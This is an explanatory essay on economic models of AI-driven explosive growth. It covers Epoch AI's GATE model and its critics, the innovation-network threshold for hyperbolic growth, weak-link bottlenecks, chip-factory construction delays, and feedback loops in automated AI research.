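When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, this investment shifts out of ordinary capital years before AI produces much. During automation, world output grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

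Potlogea and Ho later compared two sets of assumptions. GATE A uses the default settings, while GATE B adds three obstacles:

| | GATE A | GATE B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | the planner counts all the benefits | the planner values $1 of research spending like 10 cents |
| Beliefs about AI | full automation is certain | 50% chance that AI never gets past 30% of tasks |
| Workers whose tasks AI takes over | move to other tasks at once | never move to other tasks |
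| Growth during automation | can exceed 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated | 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated |
| Growth around full automation | above 30% a year | above 30% a year |

In GATE A, growth passed 30% a year when AI had automated between 50% and 70% of tasks. The obstacles in GATE B delayed growth of that size but did not prevent it. Growth of 12% a year would still match the best years of the East Asian economies in the 20th century.

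The model's results for the first few years are not believable. By default, the planner puts 24% of world output, or $25 trillion, into AI in 2025. That is roughly 80 times the sum of Epoch AI's own starting values for hardware and research spending. World output then grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. Epoch AI says GATE's results are not its forecasts and recommends the model for studying general patterns.

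The low returns to research money help explain why some obstacles made so little difference. Potlogea and Ho found that discounting the value of research barely changed investment in 2025. With λ at 0.14, counting each research dollar as ten cents lowers the progress the planner expects from a given budget by only 28%. The discount also does not apply to hardware purchases, although a company that buys chips may likewise capture only part of the value they create. When Potlogea and Ho added uncertainty about automation, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level.

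Uncertainty in GATE B affects only what the planner believes. AI always goes on to automate every task, and the planner stops doubting this once AI has automated more than 30% of them. GATE B therefore covers the case in which investors turn out to have been too cautious, but not the case in which their caution was justified.

Potlogea and Ho take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also give reasons investors might hold back, including future regulation, taxes on AI profits and the unknown cost of automating physical work. They concede that investors may see flaws in the model that its makers have missed. The model's optimal investment is some 80 times actual spending, and such flaws seem at least as likely to explain that gap as a mistake by nearly every investor.

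### What slows the acceleration and what stops it

Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot yet do are weaker than skeptics believe. The production formula shows why. Suppose AI goes from performing 30% of tasks to performing 40%, with as many digital workers as anyone could use, while ordinary capital stays the same. Output then rises by these amounts:

| | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers never move |
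|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.65 (default) | 29% | 17% |
| ρ = −5 (strongest bottlenecks in GATE's range) | 13% | 2% |

Raising the automation share by ten percentage points requires a training run about 4.6 times as large. If the share rises that much in one year, output can grow 29% in that year. In this phase, growth depends mainly on how fast the automation share rises.

Growth still exceeds 10% with strong bottlenecks alone or immobile workers alone, and only the two together nearly remove it. The comparison of GATE A and GATE B did not include that combination, because GATE B keeps ρ at its default. The case against bottlenecks is therefore weaker than it looks, although it is hardly realistic to assume that nobody ever changes jobs.

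According to Epoch AI, the other parameters that matter most are the amount of computing needed for full automation and the range over which automation happens. Fradkin narrowed that range from 55% to 40% of the distance between the 2025 training run and full automation, which delayed the large rise in growth from 2027 to 2028. Benzell raised the requirement for full automation to 10^41 FLOP, the highest value the website allows, but world output in the model still grew 10% in 2030. He objects that such a model should at least allow for a future without takeoff.

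This is partly because the planner invests more money when the problem is harder. An impatient planner would invest less. Epoch AI lets users raise the 1.45 in the discount rate to as much as 6. At 6, the planner would require a return of about 23% a year even if consumption grew only 3%. Benzell suspects that real people would cut their saving more sharply than the planner does, because people who expect to be rich later would rather spend now.

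A permanent limit on what AI can do would end the acceleration. If AI could never do more than 80% of tasks, even unlimited digital workers could raise the combined work W to only about 60 times what people could do alone. Once the economy had adjusted, output would grow only as fast as the population, which grows 0.25% a year in GATE. There could still be a very large boom before the limit takes hold, and Epoch AI finds that those years look much the same as in the default case.

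With full automation, the exponent p is one, as in the goods sector of Davidson's model. Growth still speeds up for a while because chips and software keep improving, but it levels off as they approach their limits. Users can add a fixed input such as land, which has no effect by default. Giving it a weight of 0.3 in production lowers p to 0.7, and growth eventually fades.

GATE cannot be used to settle whether AI would cause hyperbolic growth, because it holds all technology other than AI fixed, as the constant A. Epoch AI chose this partly for convenience. If AI advanced technology in general, the result would often be hyperbolic growth, which the optimization program cannot handle. The steady growth at the end is therefore partly a result of this simplification.

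Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are probably poor near full automation and afterward. In the model, training is valuable mainly because it lets AI take over more human tasks, so the planner stops training once none are left. In reality, AI that could do things no person can might still be very valuable.

### Reviews by Golub and Greenblatt

Epoch AI asked outside experts to comment on the model and published two of the reviews. In one, the economist Ben Golub expected GATE's treatment of technical progress to become a benchmark for economists. Golub especially liked that in GATE, better software upgrades old chips but better hardware does not.

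Golub's main worry was that GATE holds ρ constant. This parameter describes how well AI and people substitute for each other, which should change as AI improves, because AI that assists an experienced employee today may later supervise or replace that employee. Golub thought many of GATE's results might be fragile for this reason. In the *GATE* paper, Epoch AI accepts that the relationship is probably more complex than a single constant can describe, but keeps the constant for simplicity.

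Golub also objected to the idea that GATE lets the world accumulate labor. In Golub's description, a digital worker is a program that someone switches on and off, and algorithms and chips are what accumulate. Epoch AI calls its wording a metaphor. The equations are the same either way, but Golub's description suits the reinvestment loop better because it draws attention to who owns the chips.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected instead that GATE's takeoff is too slow. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he says GATE explains better than earlier models how automation makes money that pays for chip factories. But he considers some of its assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring superhuman AI. Even the 95th-percentile scenario on the website was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely.

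Greenblatt asks how GATE handles the falling returns to software research near its limits, and the paper has an equation for this. His other questions are harder to answer, because AI in GATE speeds up research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on it. AI never replaces human researchers or helps to build chip factories faster, since a and χ stay the same however capable it becomes. GATE also sets aside no computing power for research experiments, although Greenblatt thought experiments used more computing power than training or useful inference did.

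Potlogea and Ho agree that GATE leaves out what many people mean by a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without much economic growth. In GATE, software could become hundreds of times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. Potlogea and Ho add that GATE is criticized as both too slow and too fast, and see this as a reason for moderate confidence in fast growth. But the errors may not cancel out, because leaving out AI researchers makes the model's predicted growth too slow, leaving out robots and scarce training data makes it too fast, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

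Rules and customs could also slow adoption, but GATE's planner uses AI for a task as soon as the benefits exceed the cost. In *On Not Feeling the AGI*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that by ignoring regulatory, legal and social frictions, Epoch AI has skipped the questions that matter most if there is no takeoff. Epoch AI has said that a later version of GATE might include laws that reserve some jobs, such as judging, for people.

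### One planner and no firms

Epoch AI used a social planner to avoid what it calls "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". Any model with companies needs assumptions about how many there are, what they charge and whether they copy each other's advances. GATE avoids these assumptions by treating the world as one decision maker with one stock of chips and one training run.

Golub explains that this shortcut is harmless if markets are complete enough and companies receive the full value of their research, because competition then leads to the same investment as the planner's choice. GATE would then be a reasonable guide to the total amount of computing in the world. In practice, companies that cannot capture all the benefits of research will invest too little, while companies racing for a monopoly may invest too much. Fradkin guesses that underinvestment is the stronger effect.

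Competition can also waste computing. Benzell points out that several leading companies train similar models separately, while the planner trains only one. He suggests dividing GATE's training figures by five. With the default settings, a run one fifth the size means about 11 percentage points less automation. If training runs grow fivefold each year, this delays automation by roughly one year, so it matters much less for the speed of growth than for who has the best model.

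GATE does not model who ends up with the computing power. The typical household owns every chip and receives all the output, so the results are the same whether one company holds the whole stock or a hundred companies hold 1% each. The model also has no prices, wages or interest rates from which to calculate anyone's profits.

GATE models only the total stock of chips and has no rule for dividing new ones among the companies that want them, a division that adjustment costs can affect. If a company with rich backers ordered enough chips to push new hardware from 50% to 80% of the world's stock, the cost of the last dollar's worth of chips would rise from $8 to nearly $18. In a competitive market, every other buyer would also have to pay the higher price. A company that relied on its own revenue might then be unable to replace its old chips, and would shrink while the world's stock grew.

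## The 2026 innovation-network model: how much automation makes growth explosive

GATE holds all technology other than AI fixed, and its AI systems never do research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) drops both restrictions. Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, wrote it with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. They take the automation share in each sector as given, rather than forecasting how capable AI will become, and ask whether growth at those shares is explosive, by which they mean hyperbolic.

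The model's economy has one sector that produces goods and services and three that do research: one on AI software, one on computing hardware and one on all other technology. AI can do part of the work in each sector. Progress in one sector helps the others, which is why the model is called an "innovation network".

### Building the condition

Start with software research done by people alone. It follows the same kind of equation as in GATE, with S for software efficiency and R for research effort:

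growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × R^λ

The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. If research effort grows 3% a year, software eventually improves by r × 3% a year. When people do all the research, long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

If AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up when r is above one and slows down when r is below one, as in Davidson's 2023 model. If AI does only a fraction f of the research tasks, doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles research effort, and the condition for progress to speed up becomes r × f > 1.

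Hardware research adds a second route. AI researchers run on chips, so cheaper computing gives software research more AI researchers, and better software does the same for hardware research. Suppose 1% more effective compute eventually leads to 0.5% better software and 0.6% cheaper computing. Either sector's progress would die out with only its own feedback. Together they add 1.1% to effective compute, more than the initial 1%, so the next round is bigger.

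The last route is through output. AI that helps produce goods raises output directly, and AI that does general research raises it by improving technology. If the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, 1% more output buys 1% more chips. This is the reinvestment loop, and its contribution goes into the same sum.

### The calibrated condition

With estimates for each link, growth is explosive when

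f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + 0.53 × f(general research) + f(production) > 1

Each coefficient is the percentage that a sector would add to effective compute, after a 1% rise in effective compute, if AI did all of the sector's work. For the two computing sectors, the coefficient equals r. It is 1 for software, based on estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) in *Estimating Idea Production*. For hardware it is 5, close to the 5.2 in Davidson's 2023 model. The hardware value comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose work also supplied the economy-wide r of 0.32.

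The other two coefficients depend on labor's share of production. Wages make up about 60% of output, and income from ordinary capital makes up the other 40%. If AI did all the work, 1% more effective compute would raise output by 0.6% with the same buildings and machines. But higher output also pays for more buildings and machines. The first 0.6% leads to 0.6% more capital, which adds another 0.24% to output, and so on. The total is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 1%. For general research, the same multiplier raises 0.32 to 0.32 ÷ 0.6, or 0.53.

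The table works out the sum for several patterns of automation.

| Share of tasks AI performs | Software | Hardware | General research | Production | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every sector | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 13.3% in every sector | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 16.7% in software and hardware research, none elsewhere | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% in software research, none elsewhere | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
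| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.33 |

With equal automation everywhere, the threshold is 1 ÷ 7.53, or about 13%. This percentage covers only work that people do today, not tasks that machines took over long ago. Takeoff in Davidson's 2023 model starts at a higher share, 20%, but that figure covers only cognitive tasks.

Automation has large effects even below the threshold. With a sum of 0.5, an initial 1% gain in effective compute leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. With a sum of 0.9, the total is 10%. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 8% of tasks would double the rate at which the economy can grow steadily. Automating only another five percentage points would make growth explosive.

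Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold in a similar way, from elasticities that can also describe a single firm.

### What reinvestment adds

If AI automates only software and hardware research, it does not raise output, so the money available for chips does not grow. The threshold is then about 17%. Automating production and general research as well lowers it to 13%. By this measure, output growth accounts for 1.53 of the 7.53 points of total feedback, or about a fifth. In Davidson's 2023 model, the loop through sales and chip purchases was also weaker than the loops through research.

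But the 17% case still depends on using output to buy chips, since better designs help only through new purchases. If all purchases stopped, the hardware term and both output terms would vanish, leaving only software research. With a coefficient of 1, even full automation of software research would raise the sum only to the threshold.

The hardware term contributes to growth even if the chip budget stays constant. At GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year, about two thirds of the chips in use drop out within three years, and newer designs replace them. If computing per dollar has doubled in the meantime, the same budget buys twice as much computing power. So 6.53 of the 7.53 points depend on continued chip purchases, but only 1.53 depend on the budget growing with output.

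Chip design is the most valuable place to automate because the hardware coefficient is so large. Raising automation in hardware research from 5% to 10% adds 0.25 to the sum, as much as raising it from 5% to 30% in production. The column puts the advantage of hardware research over goods production at about ten times, but the ratio of their coefficients is five. Ten is roughly right for the advantage over general research, where the ratio is about 9 (5 ÷ 0.53).

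### Why the savings rate drops out

The condition does not include the reinvestment share because it involves only percentage changes. Whether an economy always spends 2% or 20% of its output on chips, it buys 1% more chips when output rises by 1%. The economy that spends 20% has a larger stock of chips at every date and reaches any given growth rate sooner, but each round of feedback is proportionally as strong in both.

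As long as people still do part of the work in production, a low reinvestment share delays the explosion in this model but does not prevent it. The stock of chips settles at a low level, but research continues. The increasing returns come from technology, and ideas do not wear out. The simplest loop, by contrast, could shrink at a low reinvestment share even with increasing returns.

A reinvestment share that kept falling toward zero would be a different matter. Trammell and Korinek argue that savings will not fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth. Their argument starts from the same rule as GATE's discount rate:

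return on savings = impatience + η × growth rate of consumption

η measures how quickly extra money loses its value to a household as the household gets richer. With GATE's values, 5% for impatience and 1.45 for η, a household that can earn 30% a year on its savings will want its consumption to grow about 17% a year. If it can earn 100%, it will want its consumption to grow 66% a year.

When machines keep getting better at producing more machines, the return on savings rises without limit, and so does the rate at which households want their consumption to grow. Consumption can grow that fast only if production keeps up, which requires continued investment. Households therefore keep saving, though perhaps a smaller fraction of their income than before.

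The exception is a household whose η keeps rising as it gets richer. Such a household cares less and less about additional consumption, and might eventually see no reason to save, whatever the return. But η would have to rise quickly and without limit to stop the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek also consider who receives the income. AI is likely to shift income from workers to owners of capital, who currently save more. In some economists' models, however, retirees own most of the capital and spend it.

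This argument applies better to buying chips than to research, whose benefits go partly to rivals and customers. In Trammell and Korinek's version, machines improve without anyone paying for it, but in the network model someone has to fund the research.

### The simulated dates

Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train AI to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. They had AI take over a set share of tasks in the simulation and calculated when output would reach infinity, which they call the singularity.

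| Share of tasks AI performs | Sum in the condition | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |

The body of the paper gives the last two dates the wrong way round, but the caption of the figure has them right.

The date of the singularity depends on more than the sum. Full software automation gives a smaller sum than 20% automation everywhere, yet it leads to the singularity three years earlier. A likely reason is that software initially improves faster than chips and its gains take effect at once. With 20% automation everywhere, two thirds of the sum comes from hardware research, which has no effect until people buy new hardware.

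The dates also depend on how much the economy invests. The simulations assume investment rates of 41% and 25% of output, which Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic, and a run in their Appendix C is slower. The investment rate affects only the timing, so unrealistic rates weaken the six-year figure but not the 13% threshold. None of the three dates allows for the time needed to build chip factories.

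The research equation is also least reliable when growth is fastest. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI discuss the equation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Economists designed it for a whole economy in which research effort grows a few percent a year. It places no limit on how much research people or AI systems can do in parallel, so an unlimited number of researchers would produce unlimited progress almost at once. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The equation becomes doubtful in the last few years of the simulation, which produce most of the growth.

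### How firm the coefficients are

The evidence for the software coefficient covers several kinds of software, and the results differ widely:

| Software | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error of 0.15 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (AI that learns from rewards) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
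| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Erdil and colleagues' best data came from computer chess. Volunteers keep improving the chess engine Stockfish, and the project records the engine's playing strength and the number of tests run each day. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in strength into savings in computing power and used the number of tests to measure research effort. Their fitted value of r was below one, but not by enough to rule out a value above one. Dividing growth in efficiency (55% a year) by growth in testing (23%) would have given 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

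For each of the other four, they had a single figure for the average speed of progress, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals that depend partly on what Erdil and colleagues assumed before looking at the data.

This uncertainty matters little if automation is equal across sectors. The threshold is 13.3% with a software coefficient of 1, 14.2% with 0.5, and 9.9% with 3.54. The uncertainty matters more when software research is fully automated and the other sectors are not. At the chess value of 0.83, AI would have to perform about 2.7% of tasks in the other sectors for growth to be explosive. At 0.5, it would have to perform 7.7%. The main simulation assumes only 5%, so it would no longer have a singularity.

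Software researchers also need chips for experiments, which more efficient AI workers do not supply. Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending and staff that computing power makes up about two thirds of the input to software research and labor about one third. Their figures give an r of about 0.96. If the number of AI researchers grows while the chips available for experiments stay the same, only the labor third of the input grows. The effective returns then fall to a third, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below one.

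Reinvestment eases this bottleneck by supplying more chips for experiments. If experiments make up two thirds of the input and depend on the amount of hardware but not on the efficiency of AI software, the software term at full automation falls from 1 to 0.6, rather than to a third. In the main case, the sum then falls from 1.33 to 0.93, just below the threshold of one. It would reach one again with 6.1% automation elsewhere instead of 5%, so the six-year singularity depends on a narrow margin.

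A bottleneck of this kind can still allow a large one-time acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which chips and researchers are poor substitutes (ρ = −0.2). With that formula, an unlimited supply of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would make software progress about 30 times faster.

The evidence for the general research coefficient is weaker still. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom's data for the US economy from 1948 to 2014 and could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity both rose so steadily that the 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations, at least for telling λ and β apart. But the threshold hardly depends on this coefficient, and would be 14.3% if the coefficient were zero.

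The hardware coefficient needs much closer scrutiny, because halving it from 5 to 2.5 would raise the threshold for equal automation to about 20%. Erdil and colleagues note that other researchers have criticized Bloom's measure of research effort, and that this criticism is strongest for computer chips. The condition also treats the returns as constants, whereas Davidson's 2023 model and GATE both let hardware progress slow as it approaches physical limits. Past returns may be a good guide to whether growth starts to accelerate, but they are a much weaker guide to how long it could continue.

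Land and other natural resources make less difference. If a fixed factor received 10% of income, output would respond less to AI workers and to capital. The coefficient for production would fall to about 0.84, and the threshold would rise from 13.3% to between 13.6% and 13.7%. The effect is small because most of the feedback comes from research, which does not use the fixed factor in this model. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' actual share of income below 5%, and it is not rising much. People use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth.

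A resource that nothing else could replace would be a harder limit. As the economy grew, the resource's owners would receive a rising share of all income, and growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future.

### Weak links

All the thresholds so far depend on the assumption that plenty of work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. Davidson's 2023 model made this assumption only in its simplified equations. When it holds, AI's weight in a sector equals the share of tasks AI performs there, however cheap its work becomes.

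Jones and Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that the scarcest tasks, or weak links, limit total output. Jones's example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of these bottlenecks by σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is how much the mix of tasks shifts when one of them becomes cheaper. Their σ of 0.3 corresponds to a ρ of −2.3, a much stronger bottleneck than in Davidson's 2023 model or in GATE.

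Suppose that AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of all spending, while the other tasks stayed as they are. Output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software work would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to cognitive work, which they put at a third of output. Infinite productivity there would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by 18% if σ is 0.3.

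These are one-time gains with a fixed set of automated tasks, so they do not directly contradict the explosion condition. But they show what happens to AI's weight as AI work becomes abundant. The condition needs a weight of about 13% in every sector, and with weak links the weight can be far smaller than the share of tasks. If AI puts 100 times as much work into each of its tasks as people put into each of theirs, AI has to perform the following share of tasks to have a weight of 13%:

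| Strength of bottlenecks | Share of tasks AI has to perform |
|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (the network model's main case) | 13% |
| ρ = −0.5 (Davidson's 2023 model) | 61% |
| ρ = −0.65 (GATE) | 75% |
| ρ = −2.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 99.99% |

So the 13% threshold refers to AI's weight in the economy, and it applies to the number of tasks only if there are no bottlenecks.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter. They call AI's falling weight "endogenous dampening" but argue that automation can offset it, because AI takes over more tasks as it improves, which raises its weight again. Growth can still be explosive if this happens fast enough.

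How fast automation must proceed depends heavily on ρ. Each time AI's work per task grows tenfold relative to people's, the ratio of AI's tasks to people's tasks has to rise by a factor of 10^(−ρ) to keep AI's weight constant. With ρ at −0.5, that factor is about 3, so once AI does most tasks, the number left to people must shrink by about two thirds. With ρ at −2.3, the factor is about 200, and people can keep only about one in 200 of their tasks. The reply shows that bottlenecks do not rule out an explosion, but it does not show that automation will be fast enough.

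Some of Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence counts against the network model's main assumption. They estimate that machines performed 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If abundant work on some tasks made up for scarcity on others, capital's share of income should have risen by a similar amount, but it rose only from 35% to 42%. Weak links would explain the small rise, since the tasks that machines took over also became cheaper.

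The estimate of past automation is very uncertain, however. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list important tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated over the decades. They call this measurement "heroic". In their main calculation, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. If automation was half as fast as estimated, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

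Jones and Tonetti's own model can also produce explosive growth. Its threshold is much like the network model's, with growth becoming explosive if Φ, a measure of total feedback, exceeds one. Part of Φ comes from reinvestment, because better machines raise output and the extra output buys more machines. Machines receive about 36% of income in the long run, so reinvestment multiplies the benefit of better machines by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 1.6.

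If machines keep improving at the pace typical of private business, Φ is 0.95. US growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. A Φ so close to one implies eventual growth of 19% a year, but reaching that rate takes a very long time. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and reaches infinity around 2060. Jones and Tonetti treat these two cases as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them.

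They call the second explosion "notably slow", though still only a few decades away. They may since have revised its speed upward. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) quotes 13% growth by 2040 for their fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, with automation coming earlier than Jones considers possible. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the importance of weak links.

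The two models therefore differ more in how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks than in whether an explosion is possible. Jones and Tonetti's fast case starts from the record of one industry, while the network model's six-year case assumes the automation and leaves out the bottlenecks. The speed matters less if some essential tasks always require people. When Jones and Tonetti permanently reserve 3% of tasks for people, growth still accelerates for decades, but it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their work.

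## Chip factories and construction delays: how long one round of reinvestment takes

The network model's condition for explosive growth is the same whether a round of feedback takes a month or five years. The model's simulated singularity dates also leave out the time needed to build chip factories. How long a round takes depends on how AI's owners turn their income into computing power.

A single company can usually add computing power fastest by buying chips from existing factories. To get more computing power than those factories can supply, the world as a whole needs better chips or more factories.

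Better chips depend partly on the manufacturing process. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC introduces a new process about every three years. It started volume production with its 3-nanometer process in late 2022 and its 2-nanometer process in late 2025, and it plans to start with the next, A14, in 2028. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that A14 chips would run 10% to 15% faster than 2-nanometer chips at the same power. Designers such as Nvidia can improve their chips between new processes. Some changes take far longer. According to Ord, it would take decades to design a successor to today's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon.

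A new factory takes three to five years to reach full production. Wei estimated two to three years for construction and another one to two to increase production to full volume, and told analysts that there were "no shortcuts". In April 2026, TSMC had already finished constructing its second Arizona factory but did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027. In October it announced another factory in Tainan. Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, reports that production there is planned to start in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, so TSMC had probably begun preparing earlier.

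More money does not shorten these times much. TSMC planned to invest close to $56 billion in 2026, after $101 billion in the previous three years combined, and Wei still expected capacity to stay very tight. TSMC was also converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production and getting more silicon wafers out of its existing factories. Both are faster than building new factories, but a company can convert a given production line only once. GATE models the delay as an adjustment cost that makes fast expansion expensive, but a planner who pays it gets the hardware without waiting for a factory.

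A wait of several years slows even steady growth. In the simplest loop, with a reinvestment share of 50%, hardware bought from one year's income was in use the next year, and the stock grew 20% a year. If the owners first have to build factories, and the hardware starts work three years later than that, the stock eventually grows only about 9% a year. With a share of 70%, growth falls from 40% to about 15%. The share needed for any growth stays at 30%, because the delay doesn't change how many worn-out chips each year's purchases eventually replace.

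### Three loops and their odds

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill ask what happens after AI takes over all the work of improving AI. They distinguish a software loop, a chip technology loop (AI designs better chips and better ways to make them) and a chip production loop (AI and robots build more chips). For each, they estimate r, here the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles, and the chance that the loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The table's last column adds rough times for one round, from Ord for software and from TSMC for chips.

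| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that it suffices alone | Time for one round today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | about 50% | months, for better training methods |
| Chip technology | about 4, or less near physical limits | about 65% | about 3 years, for a new manufacturing process |
| Chip production | 1, plus any improvement in robots | about 80% | 3 to 5 years, for a new factory |

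Chip production has the lowest r, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give it the highest probability of r exceeding one. A loop's r can be certain to exceed one even if it does so only slightly.

Their reasoning starts with robots that can do all the work of building chip factories, including building more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r is one before any technical progress. More robots also mean more chips, which can run more AI systems that work on improving robots. If this makes robots any better, r rises above one. Scarce raw materials lower r, because each additional ton takes more work to mine. Davidson and colleagues reply that innovation has historically more than made up for such scarcity.

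They also compare the loop with the growth of the human population, in which more people also meant more ideas. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

This is the same argument that Erdil and Besiroglu make for the whole economy, and it starts from the same assumption, that robots can replace every worker in the supply chain, from the mine to the factory floor. The 80% is a judgment about what would happen once such robots exist. It doesn't cover whether or when they will arrive, or regulation and other human decisions that could slow the process.

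To estimate r for chip technology, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from a value of about 5 for hardware research and cut it to 3, assuming that thinking makes up 60% of the work. They double that to 6, because more computing power also allows more capable AI, and then lower it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. These adjustments are guesses, but r would have to fall by another three quarters to reach 1.

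A newer paper on the software loop, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations with the stock of chips held fixed. In its model, AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it already does and also become able to take over further tasks, and the slower of the two sets the pace. The paper estimates the returns on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The 49% is close to Forethought's 50% mostly because both estimates are very near the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

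Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add up the r values when loops work together. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% for all three loops. If their estimates for the individual loops were independent, the chance that at least one loop would be enough on its own would already be 96.5%. They chose a lower number because the loops share weaknesses. For example, extra intelligence might turn out to be of little use in research, which would weaken all three.

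All these percentages are personal judgments, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call their paper a "rough research note". The order of the percentages is more informative than their exact values. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill still see a stronger case for self-improvement in physical industry than in software. But the loop they consider most likely to accelerate also has the longest rounds.

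### Rounds of fixed length

When r is above one, each doubling takes less time than the one before, but each round of reinvestment can take just as long. If a factory always takes four years to build, output can still double faster, but only if the owners start more factories at once. Ord calls the time for one trip round a loop its generation time. Ord writes about AI research, but the same mathematics applies to a loop that runs through factories.

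Suppose each round of reinvestment takes two years and adds hardware equal to the square of the existing stock, measured in multiples of the starting stock. In a continuous equation, new hardware contributes to growth as soon as it exists, and the stock reaches infinity after two years. With separate rounds, the stock only doubles in that time. It reaches 6 times its original size after four years, 42 times after six, 1,806 times after eight and about 3.3 million times after ten.

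This growth is much faster than exponential. The stock doubles in the first round and grows 43-fold in the fourth. But the stock is finite at every date, as it is in any loop whose rounds have a minimum length. Ord concludes that we should by default expect a loop with increasing returns to grow this way, faster than exponentially but without a singularity. A falling doubling time therefore does not show that a singularity is approaching.

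### Rounds that get shorter

The result changes if the rounds themselves get shorter. Ord's example comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. If AI does the research behind faster computers, then doubling their speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, who need only half as long for the next doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and

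2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

The table compares this with rounds that always take two years and with rounds that stop shrinking at six months. Computing power doubles in every round.

| Rounds completed | Computing power | Rounds of two years | Each round half as long as the last | Half as long, but never under six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | year 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | year 4 | year 3 | year 3 |
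| 3 | 8 times | year 6 | year 3.5 | year 3.5 |
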